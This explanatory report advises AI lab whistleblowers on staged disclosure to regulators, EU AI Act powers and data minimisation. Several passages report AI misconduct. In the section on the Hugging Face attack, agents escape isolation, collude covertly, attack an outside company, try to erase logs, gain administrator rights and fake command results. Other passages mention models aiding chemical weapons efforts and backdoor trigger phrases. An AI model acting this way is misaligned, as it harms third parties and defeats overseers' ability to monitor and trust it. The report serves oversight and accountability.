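AI developers usually publish the results of their weapons tests as conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's tests, concludes from those on chemical and biological weapons that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk from help with known weapons of these kinds as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low, but with substantial uncertainty. Its table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]".

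Developers also withhold material for commercial reasons. Anthropic explains in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that the internal version contains proprietary information, information that could help attackers and preliminary analyses. Only the information that could help attackers is hazardous. If a company does not say which reason applies to which passage, readers cannot tell whether it withheld a passage to protect the public or to protect itself.

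A developer can reveal a great deal about a biological hazard without giving the hazardous details. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. Anthropic later searched the conversations with a model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

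Readers learn the cause, length and scale of the failure without seeing any of the biology, but they have to trust Anthropic about the 62 transcripts. The company also removed another incident from the same report entirely. It had asked its Mythos 5 model to review a draft, and it published the model's criticism that the report could have included a more abstract account of the removed incident. A model's review of its own developer is weak evidence, but the criticism is reasonable because a company can usually disclose at least an incident's type and severity.

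A description can also be too abstract to be useful. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that two models had knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapon development "in small ways". A reader cannot tell from that phrase alone how often this happened or how much the help mattered.

### When an outsider reads the full text

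An outside reviewer who sees the unredacted text can check what a developer has removed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work or other organizations. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers considered four points:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
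- whether its stated reasons were right
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and justified. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in place, which gave readers some assurance that the company had not quietly cut anything else. Some of the redacted material was important to METR's conclusions about how the models differed, so METR asked Anthropic to summarise it for the public. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

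Anthropic removed five passages from its next sabotage report, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR broadly accepted all five redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) but corrected some details. METR said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the safety redaction also protected the company's operational security. It also said that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside.

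These reviews are useful but not fully independent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, a power METR wants to remove in future. METR did not judge whether the company should have published everything it shared privately. The reviews covered sabotage, so they do not show whether a reviewer could check a biological claim as easily.

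Even a short statement about redactions can help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. For an earlier report involving OpenAI, METR's Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material removed, such as longer extracts from a model's reasoning. A whistleblower could likewise tell the regulator what she has left out and why.

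### What a summary can hide

A summary can make a weak experiment look strong. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that no participant in an internal survey believed Claude Opus 4.6 met its threshold for automating AI research. The survey had only 16 participants, and Anthropic had contacted five of them to clarify answers that initially suggested a higher risk. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later told the reviewers that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The most reassuring answer on the form also covered any probability below 50%, so even 16 such answers would not have shown that the risk was very low.

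The best response is staged disclosure. The whistleblower starts with a short report and adds detail only when the recipient asks for it. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions during its March 2026 review. Some answers resolved its concerns, while another revealed problems with an experiment testing whether the model could secretly complete suspicious tasks. The number of participants, the wording of the answers, the grading method and similar facts are rarely hazardous, so a whistleblower can often include them from the start.

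A claim about severity is harder to check without the prompts. *Review of the CB risk determination*, by outside reviewers who had only public evidence, assesses Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed that the conclusion was probably correct, but noted that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons. They also estimated that human participants in one test had two to ten times the model's resources, and they could not be sure whether the test had underestimated the model.

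Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds a similar problem across companies. Readers can clearly interpret only the benchmarks, which are sets of short, computer-graded questions. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the rest, the companies publish too little to show what a score means.

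For claims like these, a specialist has to see the prompts and answers at a later stage. The outside readers recommend letting an independent assessor see all the nonpublic data and ask follow-up questions. They point out that SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, did this for a recent Anthropic risk report. The public would then get the assessor's conclusion without the dangerous material.

Staged disclosure works less well when the recipient cannot insist on an answer. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents involving its models in 2026, Rep. Casar's office sent a letter asking which models and types of evaluation the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered. The office also asked for the task prompts and what the models' reasoning showed. It could ask such precise questions because of the first disclosure, but it complained that Anthropic had not fully answered earlier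 ones. A single member of Congress cannot compel a company to reply, but a regulator may be able to.

The hardest problem is that describing a hazard can give away the idea behind it. A reader who learns that an unexpected method works may not need the protocol. Software vendors face a similar problem when attackers compare a program before and after an update to find out what the vendor fixed. Disclosing in stages can't protect an idea that was in the first report, so the whistleblower should name only the general type of hazard there and save the method for a specialist. She can still make the report specific by including pointers such as a run number, which an investigator can use to find exactly where to look but which is almost useless to an outsider.

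### The evaluator's failed biology test

Suppose the failed test in the evaluator's case concerned biological weapons. She could divide her disclosure into three stages.

| Stage | What the regulator receives | What the regulator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| First report | The run number and date, the number of attempts and failures, the company's own severity rating, and the names of the people who graded the answers | Compare the test with the company's risk report and order the company to keep the records |
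| After a first request | The grading rules, a general account of the test, and extracts with the biology removed | Judge whether the test was sound |
| After a specialist's request | The prompts and full answers, preferably from the company's own files and in a secure room | Confirm how dangerous the answers were |

The evaluator should quote the company's severity rating instead of explaining in her own words why the answers were dangerous, because a clear explanation could be more useful to an attacker than the rambling original. She should also check her pointers, because a file name might reveal a pathogen or a technique. If it does, she can give the run number alone. If she is not a biologist, she may not be able to tell which technical passages are safe, so she should leave out any she is unsure about and tell the regulator she has done so.

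The regulator may never need the third stage if she is reporting only the omission. It would need that stage if she warned that the model is dangerous, because the company could claim that the answers contained only what a student could find in a textbook. In the EU, a request from the regulator would also strengthen her argument that she reasonably believed the extra disclosure was necessary.

If the evaluator has to send the transcripts early because she expects the company to delete them, she should first tell the regulator that they contain hazardous biological information and ask for a secure way to deliver them to someone qualified to read them. She should not attach them to an ordinary email or upload them to a general complaints portal.

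## Which AI records does a safety regulator need?

Staged disclosure works only if the regulator can later get the remaining material from the whistleblower or the company. The SEC's experience suggests that a few specific pointers can be enough to start a case. A safety regulator may need far more to finish one, but the employee may not have to supply it.

### Leads without files

One proposal would let AI employees describe a violation but not hand over the company's files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers how countries could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI projects. It combines technical monitoring of AI chips with three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence gathering.

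In the whistleblower program, the company and the inspectors would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose. Employees could give high-level descriptions of possible violations and "information to investigate further", in effect leads for the inspectors. They could not transfer models, data or code digitally, except through technology that lets inspectors test files without getting a readable copy.

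The company would regularly send employees to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the company could not tell who had reported something. On a supervised computer, each employee would read the company's official declaration about her work and say whether it matched what she knew. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but unable to see the screen, to keep her answers from the company and the company's secrets from the inspectors.

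An employee in this program only has to notice that a declaration is wrong, not recognise a violation, and many people may be able to notice. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google credited for Gemini. If a company hid a whole computing cluster, the people who knew could also include builders, chip suppliers and staff in finance or procurement.

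The paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, presents the program's effectiveness as uncertain. A company could confine a violation to a small, loyal group, and may need fewer people to carry it out as AI takes over more of the work.

The ban on files also depends on the rest of the scheme. Inspectors who can monitor chips and test declared models do not need an employee to bring them files. If her account is ambiguous, they can ask the company to explain and then focus their checks on the suspicious site or team. An authority without such powers could not follow up her lead.

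### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has many of these powers over developers of general-purpose AI models, and its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against them since 2 August 2026. Kwon and Casper found that the AI laws in California and New York give officials no way to check the risk summaries that developers send them.

The office can start by asking for documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, allows the Commission to request the documentation developers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, specify the information and set a deadline. A reference such as the fictional evaluator's run number would help officials specify what they want.

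If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* of the same European Commission text. It can also investigate serious risks from the most capable models this way, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

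The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires this access to suit the purpose of the evaluation, but allows it to include model weights, the systems that host the model and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission may also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. An employee therefore has little reason to bring the Commission a copy of material it can examine directly.

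The regulation's rules on file access give her another reason to prefer pointers. If the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings, it normally has to let the company's outside lawyers and technical experts see its file. Under Article 9, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents agrees to this access. The outside experts may not pass the documents on to the company, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. The whistleblower directive's confidentiality rules should also protect the employee's identity. But a copy can carry traces of who made it. If the Commission uses her pointer to get the same file from the company, the file is much less likely to lead back to her.

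### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, as its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

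Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Mätzler notes that the Commission titled these requests "Simple request for information", but the title alone is a weak reason for a company to ignore one. Under a separate procedure for certain AI systems, companies do not have to answer a simple request. Article 91 makes no such distinction and states that the developer "shall supply the information requested". Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers face fines if they fail to respond or give incomplete or misleading answers. Fines for breaching the Act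 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, reports that the EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their AI agents hacked outside organizations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient. The companies had also disclosed the incidents publicly before the requests, so the requests do not show how the office would treat a whistleblower's tip about something it did not already know about.

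Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts also dispute whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. A company might argue, for example, that rules for models on the market do not cover an experimental model it never meant to release. The AI Office could then be unable to use its strong legal powers when an employee reports an internal model.

### What investigators needed after the Hugging Face attack

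METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows which records outsiders used to reconstruct an AI incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

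Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on two sources:

- more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board
- about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including their unedited reasoning.

They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained among other things how the company had put the data together.

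The investigators matched messages to the agents that had written and read them. This let them follow a plan from one agent's suggestion to the actions of hundreds of others. The messages or transcripts alone would not have shown this as well.

How OpenAI selected the transcripts strongly affected the investigators' conclusions. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI searched one week of ExploitGym transcripts for the location of the message board and found 1,196. The investigators then substantially revised their account. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, but learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

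An insider could have told a regulator in one sentence how to run that better search, by giving the name of the exercise, the dates and the location of the message board. Copying the transcripts would have been far riskier and perhaps less useful. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and an employee who picked out the ones that looked suspicious could have repeated the mistake of the first search.

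A regulator must also check whether the records it receives are complete and genuine. METR took 100 random messages, looked for the action that had written each one, and estimated that its transcripts captured slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded results of their commands, though all the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. An employee with a few copied files could not have made most of these checks.

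OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed to only seven questions and could redact nonpublic information. METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They did not examine how the model's training had produced the behavior or what it might do in other circumstances.

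Answering those questions requires more than logs. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. This is a good reason to give investigators access at the company, but a poor reason to ask an employee to smuggle out a model.

### Records by allegation

The table below is an original analysis, not official guidance. It draws on the sources above and assumes that the authority can demand records from the company and has staff who understand them.

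| Allegation | Facts that let the authority open a case | Pointers to the rest | Records the authority can obtain itself | What the employee need not send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed evaluation result | What the test measured, the result, and the report that leaves it out | Run number, date, results file, names of testers and graders | Results, transcripts, grading rules, drafts of the report | Weights, training data, unrelated tests |
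| False statement to a regulator | The statement, the fact that contradicts it, and who knew | Title and date of the internal record, names of the people who approved the statement | The statement itself, drafts, approval records, internal messages | Legal advice, technical files that do not bear on the statement |
| Broken safety commitment | The text of the commitment, what the company did instead, and when | Date of the decision, name of the meeting or approval document, people who objected | Risk assessments, launch approvals, minutes | Code, weights, results that nobody disputes |
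| Unreported incident | What happened, when, who was affected, and when the company knew | Incident number, system names, location of the logs, useful search terms | Logs, transcripts, internal reviews, records from the victim | Complete logs, working exploits, user records |
| Weak security around weights | Which protection is missing, since when, and whether managers know | Title of the security audit, ticket number, team responsible | Access lists, audit reports, system settings, results of its own inspection | Weights, passwords, proof by breaking in |
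| Undeclared training run or internal deployment | Internal name of the model, start date, rough scale or use, and the declaration that omits it | Project name, computing cluster, teams involved, suppliers | Computing logs, invoices, power records, lists of internal users | Training code, training data, weights |

A false statement to a regulator may need the least technical evidence of the six, because the regulator already has the statement. The employee mainly has to identify the record that contradicts it and explain why both cannot be true. If the company replies that it measured something else, the regulator can ask for the underlying data.

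A broken commitment is easy to describe but may not be illegal. The employee should name the rule she thinks the company violated, as Frances Haugen's lawyers did, or say that she is reporting a danger rather than a violation.

Incidents often also leave records outside the company. Hugging Face published its own account of the July attack, including when it cut off the agents' access, and METR could compare that account with OpenAI's transcripts. An employee who names the victim therefore gives the authority a source that her employer does not control.

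Employees who report weak security may be tempted to prove the problem by exploiting it. An engineer who suspects that anyone in the company can download a model's weights, for example, might download them herself. This would expose her to a hacking charge and create the leak she wants to prevent. A list of who has access would be better evidence, and the regulator can ask for it.

The best witness to an undeclared training run may know little about AI. A procurement employee could report that the company had paid for thousands of chips it never declared. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also compare declared work with power use, financial records and suppliers' documents. Officials could learn from an invoice that the company had computing power it had not accounted for, but not what it had trained.

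In the EU, the employee should also name the model and give its release date if she can. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that a model's type and release date affect which duties apply, and that models already on the market when the rules began have a transition period.

### When pointers are not enough

Pointers to records are of little use to an authority that cannot demand those records. An authority may lack that power because the law does not grant it, the company is abroad, or the conduct is outside its remit. Ganz and Koch argue that having an agency with the power to act is as important as protecting whistleblowers. If the employee cannot report to an authority that can demand records, she has a stronger reason to include evidence that supports her claim without further records, such as the results page for the failed test. She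 should still check that the law protects a report to that recipient.

The Commission can order urgent measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings, but it first needs evidence that appears to show a breach of the AI Act. An extract that contradicts the company's own report could be enough, though a run number alone might not be. With such an extract, officials would not have to wait weeks for the company to answer a request.

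An authority without technical staff may struggle to interpret the files it receives, and more files can make this worse. METR's three investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, much of it on AI systems that read the transcripts for them. Those systems produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. A small state office without such specialists could do very little with the same transcripts. It would learn more from two pages in plain language that explain what the test measured, what result would have been acceptable and which specialists could confirm it.

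The authority can also use outside experts. Ganz and Koch would accept an agency that has "ready access" to technical experts instead of employing them. The Commission can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing models. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they can keep information secure and any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. These conditions are sensible, but they could count against some of the people who know the models best.

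A company may also delete records before a regulator asks for them, either to hide a violation or as a matter of routine. Baker and colleagues note that some AI companies let customers choose not to have their data stored, and suggest that even inspectors might accept storage for only a few days to protect privacy. Cost is a weak reason to delete records, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model.

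AI agents can damage the evidence too. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to erase records of their actions, and resets of their working environments removed parts of many transcripts. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held their messages, and OpenAI collected its copy of the message board the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

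An employee who knows that a record will soon disappear should say so at the top of her report and give the date, if there is one. The authority may be able to make the company preserve the record in time. If she has good reason to think the authority cannot, copying that record is much easier to justify. She should note when and how she made the copy, because a later investigator may have no original to compare it with.

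The most difficult cases involve allegations about the weights themselves. An employee might claim that the company tested one version of a model and released another, or that someone trained it to behave dangerously when it receives a secret phrase. A written account can identify the version and the phrase, but confirming the claim requires examining the model. The regulator then needs access to the weights, but it does not necessarily need the employee to send them. It could test the model on the company's own systems, where it could also check that the model was the version in use. If the company has already released the model, the employee might be able to describe a test that the regulator could run on the public product.

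### The evaluator's four packages

The evaluator should send the written account with pointers (package 1), no matter which authority she chooses. It could give the AI Office enough to justify requesting the failed test. It fits the limits that Baker and colleagues propose, and it exposes very little if it leaks. Its main weakness is that the company can deny everything until officials obtain the records, which is a serious problem if those officials have no power to demand them.

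Summaries and short extracts (package 2) are the best first report in most cases. They give officials a reason to believe the whistleblower and something to compare with the company's answer, and an official without technical training can understand a good summary. The extracts might break the ban on digital transfers of data that Baker and colleagues suggest, but the inspectors in their proposal would have ways of checking her story that most regulators lack. She should leave out the extracts if only a few people could have seen them and she needs to stay anonymous, or if she cannot separate them from hazardous detail.

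She should normally keep back the full transcripts and test code (package 3) until the authority asks for them. Officials who can demand records will get a more complete set from the company and can check how the company selected it. If the authority cannot obtain the records, or the company is likely to delete them first, she has good reason to send the transcripts of the failed test. The only code she should add is the part that graded the answers, and only if nobody could interpret the result without it. She does not need to send the company's whole collection of tests.

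She should not send the model weights (package 4). They would not help prove that the company left out a result. If she is warning that the model is dangerous, an authority with the right powers can test it at the company, and one without staff or hardware could do nothing useful with a copy. Even if she has good reason to fear that the company will delete the model, she should tell the authority exactly which version to have the company preserve rather than send a copy, because a leaked copy could do more harm than the loss of the evidence.

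## When may a whistleblower disclose users' personal data?

The evaluator's transcripts came from tests, so most of the people typing in them were her colleagues. Suppose she now learns that the same model has told seriously ill users to stop taking their medication. The evidence is in customers' conversations, which may include details about their diagnoses, debts or divorces, and about relatives who have never used the product.

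In a legal brief against handing over ChatGPT users' conversations, OpenAI (2025) wrote that people type things such as intimate letters to partners, questions about immigration status and plans for managing their money. The company was defending its own interests, but it wrote that its opponents agreed the chats contained much private material.

A whole conversation also reveals more than a single question and answer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that OpenAI likened the difference to eavesdropping on an entire conversation rather than overhearing a few seconds of it. A whistleblower can therefore protect users considerably by sending only the exchange in which the model went wrong.

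### Who has to minimise the data in Europe?

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose it is used for. This principle, called data minimisation, binds the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. The AI company is the controller of its chat logs, and an authority becomes the controller of the copies it receives.

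An employee who copies chats for her own report, without instructions from her employer, might count as a controller too. Data minimisation would then apply to her directly. But if the company sued her for breaking data protection rules, she could rely on the reasonable-belief test in Article 21 of the whistleblower directive.

Article 17 of the EU directive, as adopted, requires everyone who processes personal data under it to follow the GDPR or the equivalent rules for criminal justice authorities and EU institutions. It also forbids collecting personal data that are "manifestly not relevant for the handling of a specific report". Anyone who collects such data by accident must delete them without undue delay.

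The article does not name who has this duty, but it refers to collecting data and handling reports, which suggests that the duty falls on the staff who receive a report, at the company or the authority. An employee who attaches ten irrelevant chats has probably not breached Article 17, though she may have failed the necessity test. Data can also be unnecessary without being manifestly irrelevant. For example, a chat in which the model gave a patient good advice might not be needed to reveal the fault, but an investigator could compare it with the bad answers.

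Deleting too many chats could damage the evidence. If staff keep only the worst answers, nobody can later check how the whistleblower chose them. Staff could reduce this problem by recording how many chats they deleted and why.

The evaluator can also protect users by sending her report through the authority's official channel, which must block access by unauthorised staff. If she emails someone else at the authority, that person must forward the report "without modification" to the right staff, even if it contains irrelevant chats. For reports made inside a company, the directive expressly protects the identity of third parties mentioned in them, which would include users.

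The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, applies the same principle of minimisation in its whistleblowing guidelines. The guidelines are addressed to the institutions, so if the evaluator reported to the European Commission's AI Office, they would guide its staff in handling her report but would not limit what she could send.

### American health-privacy law

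The privacy rules under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) cover health care providers, insurers and contractors that handle patient information for them. The "minimum necessary" rule generally requires these organisations to make reasonable efforts to use, request and disclose no more patient information than they need.

A separate provision for whistleblowers, 45 CFR 164.502(j), does not limit how much patient information an employee may disclose. It applies when she believes in good faith that her organisation has broken the law, violated professional or clinical standards, or endangered patients, workers or the public. She may give the information to a health oversight agency or public health authority with power over the matter, to a suitable accreditation body, or to a lawyer she has hired to advise her.

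Like the federal trade secret immunity, this HIPAA provision depends largely on who receives the information. It is broader in one respect, since it also covers dangers that involve no violation of law. But it only prevents the employee's disclosure from counting as a HIPAA violation by her employer. She needs another law to protect her from being fired.

HIPAA would probably not cover the evaluator's company if customers described their illnesses directly to a general-purpose chatbot. It could apply if the company processed patient records for a hospital.

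### Aldrich's emails

In *Aldrich v. Rural Health Services Consortium*, a federal appeals court refused to protect an employee who had copied patient information. Law360's *When Taking Health Information Is 'Protected Activity'* (2014), an article for employers by two lawyers, describes the case. Aldrich worked for Linda Buck, the chief executive of a medical organisation, and Benny Brewster, its chief financial officer. The organisation fired Brewster, and he sued for age discrimination. Buck then emailed Aldrich and told her to delete the message and not copy anyone, because Brewster's lawyers might read it.

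Aldrich thought Buck was destroying evidence. She forwarded all the emails between them to her personal Yahoo account, including many that contained confidential patient information. Buck ordered her to erase them, and the organisation fired her when she refused.

The court held that Aldrich was not taking part in Brewster's case, because she had no claim of her own, had received no demand for the emails and had never given them to his lawyers. It also held that her copying was not a reasonable way to oppose discrimination, a requirement Kathleen Niswander had also failed to meet. The judges objected that she had sent confidential documents "indiscriminately" from a secure server to a personal account. They found that the emails were unrelated to Brewster's lawsuit and that she had violated HIPAA.

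That finding is hard to accept as applied to Buck's instruction to delete, which mentioned Brewster's lawyers. Aldrich would have had a much stronger case if she had copied only that message and given it to a lawyer. On the facts in the article, the HIPAA whistleblower provision would not have helped her, because she sent the patient information only to herself.

Law360 contrasts her with Vannoy, an employee who gave company documents to the US tax authority and later won a retaliation claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The lawyers thought privacy mattered less in his case because the documents went to the government. Joyce Quinlan's files included Social Security numbers, but she gave the files only to her lawyers. These comparisons suggest that an employee should not keep users' chats in a personal account, even if she intends to report them later.

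### The fight over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

*The New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted to examine ChatGPT conversations to see whether the model reproduced their articles. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, so both sides accepted that they would need a sample.

Judge Susan van Keulen had already calculated a sample size in another case, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Music publishers wanted to know how often Anthropic's Claude model reproduced song lyrics. Both sides expected about 6 relevant exchanges in every 100,000 and agreed on a 95% confidence level, but Anthropic proposed a 25% margin of error and the publishers proposed 5%. The judge chose about 11.3%.

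The standard formula for the sample size is *n* = *z*²(1 − *p*) / (*p* × *m*²), where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, *p* is the expected rate and *m* is the margin of error as a share of that rate. With *p* = 0.00006 and *m* = 0.113, the sample size is about 5 million exchanges, of which about 300 should be relevant. Anthropic's margin would have required about 1 million exchanges, and the publishers' about 26 million.

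In the ChatGPT case, the parties negotiated how many conversations the sample would contain. OpenAI says the news organisations first proposed more than 1.4 billion and later asked the court for 120 million, before accepting its offer of 20 million. The judges had to decide whether OpenAI must hand over the whole sample or only those conversations a search showed to be relevant.

OpenAI wanted to search the chats for the plaintiffs' names and for matching strings of words. It would have studied the remaining chats with software that sorts them by topic, so that nobody on the other side had to read them. The plaintiffs had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were specifically relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

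On 7 November 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats after removing details that directly identify the users. She thought this and an existing court order restricting the use of the material would protect the users. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she added that even the chats that did not reproduce articles were relevant to its defence, because OpenAI was relying on the many other ways people use ChatGPT.

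Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he cited three safeguards for users: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the de-identification of the chats, and the court order restricting their use. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that he also held that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome option.

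In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They dated from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) reports that these conversations were also anonymous and that the parties were due to discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential settlement conference.

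OpenAI reasonably objected that its opponents would receive millions of strangers' conversations to find a few hundred relevant to their claims. But a search finds only what the searcher thought to look for, as OpenAI's incomplete first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack later showed.

The rulings do not help an employee who wants to copy users' chats herself. OpenAI spent about two and a half months preparing and de-identifying the sample, and a judge can punish anyone who misuses it. An employee working alone cannot provide either safeguard.

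### How many chats would a regulator need?

A regulator that only wants to know whether a fault exists may need far fewer conversations. Suppose the model gives dangerous medical advice in 1% of its conversations about medication. The chance that *n* random conversations from that group all show no fault is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. A random sample of 299 therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one fault.

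| Share of conversations with the fault | Random sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.006% (the rate expected in *Concord*) | About 50,000 |

The total number of chats hardly affects these figures, as long as it is much larger than the sample. If the regulator found no fault in 299 random chats, it could be 95% confident that the true fault rate was below 1%. This assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they noticed only half, the regulator would need 598 chats.

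At a fault rate of 1%, a sample of 299 chats would contain only about three faults on average, too few to measure the rate accurately. To estimate that rate to within half a percentage point, the regulator would need about 1,500 chats. Calculations like these also help the regulator comply with data minimisation, because it can explain why it needs that number and no more.

A regulator is better placed than an employee to sample conversations at random. Every relevant conversation must have an equal chance of selection, but an employee may be able to search only part of the company's records. She would also have to open about 296 harmless conversations to find three faulty ones, which could break the company's access rules and invade the privacy of people whose chats do not support her report. If she used search terms instead, she might find dozens of bad answers but could not tell how common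 they were.

The regulator can require the company to draw the sample and can check that it left nothing out. Deleted chats are a particular problem. An order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, one of the cases against OpenAI, provided for two random samples of 5 million rows each. The first came from all conversations in a one-month period, while the second excluded temporary and deleted chats. A regulator could compare two such samples to see whether the company's ordinary records were misleading.

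Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare but terrible failure. If the model encouraged one user to commit suicide, a sample of thousands of chats would almost certainly miss it. An employee who knows about that conversation should give the regulator its reference number and date.

### Why removing names may not be enough

A conversation can identify someone without naming them. If a user mentions having a rare disease, living in a small town and running its only school, a neighbor could probably work out who they are.

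In August 2006, the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users with their names removed. Two *New York Times* reporters identified one of the users from her searches. OpenAI cited this case in its brief against the newspaper. The case shows that users can be identified from their searches, but not how often an attempt would succeed. AOL had also put the data online for anyone to study, whereas a regulator's staff have less reason to identify users and can face penalties for misusing the data. A leak would remove much of that protection.

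Removing names leaves other private details in place. OpenAI said its process took out names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove medical details, financial information or confidential source code. In *Concord*, Judge van Keulen thought it would be impractical, if not impossible, for Anthropic to review and redact every exchange in a sample of 5 million, so she let the company mark them all as confidential. But an employee sending three short extracts can check every line for private details.

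The evaluator could quote the model's dangerous answer and describe the user's question in general terms, for example by writing that someone with a chronic illness had asked about stopping a prescribed drug. She should mark what she has left out, so that nobody mistakes her description for the user's words. She should also check the quoted answer for personal details, because models often repeat details from the question. If several conversations came from the same user, she should avoid linking them unless her report depends on the connection, since each one adds clues to the person's identity.

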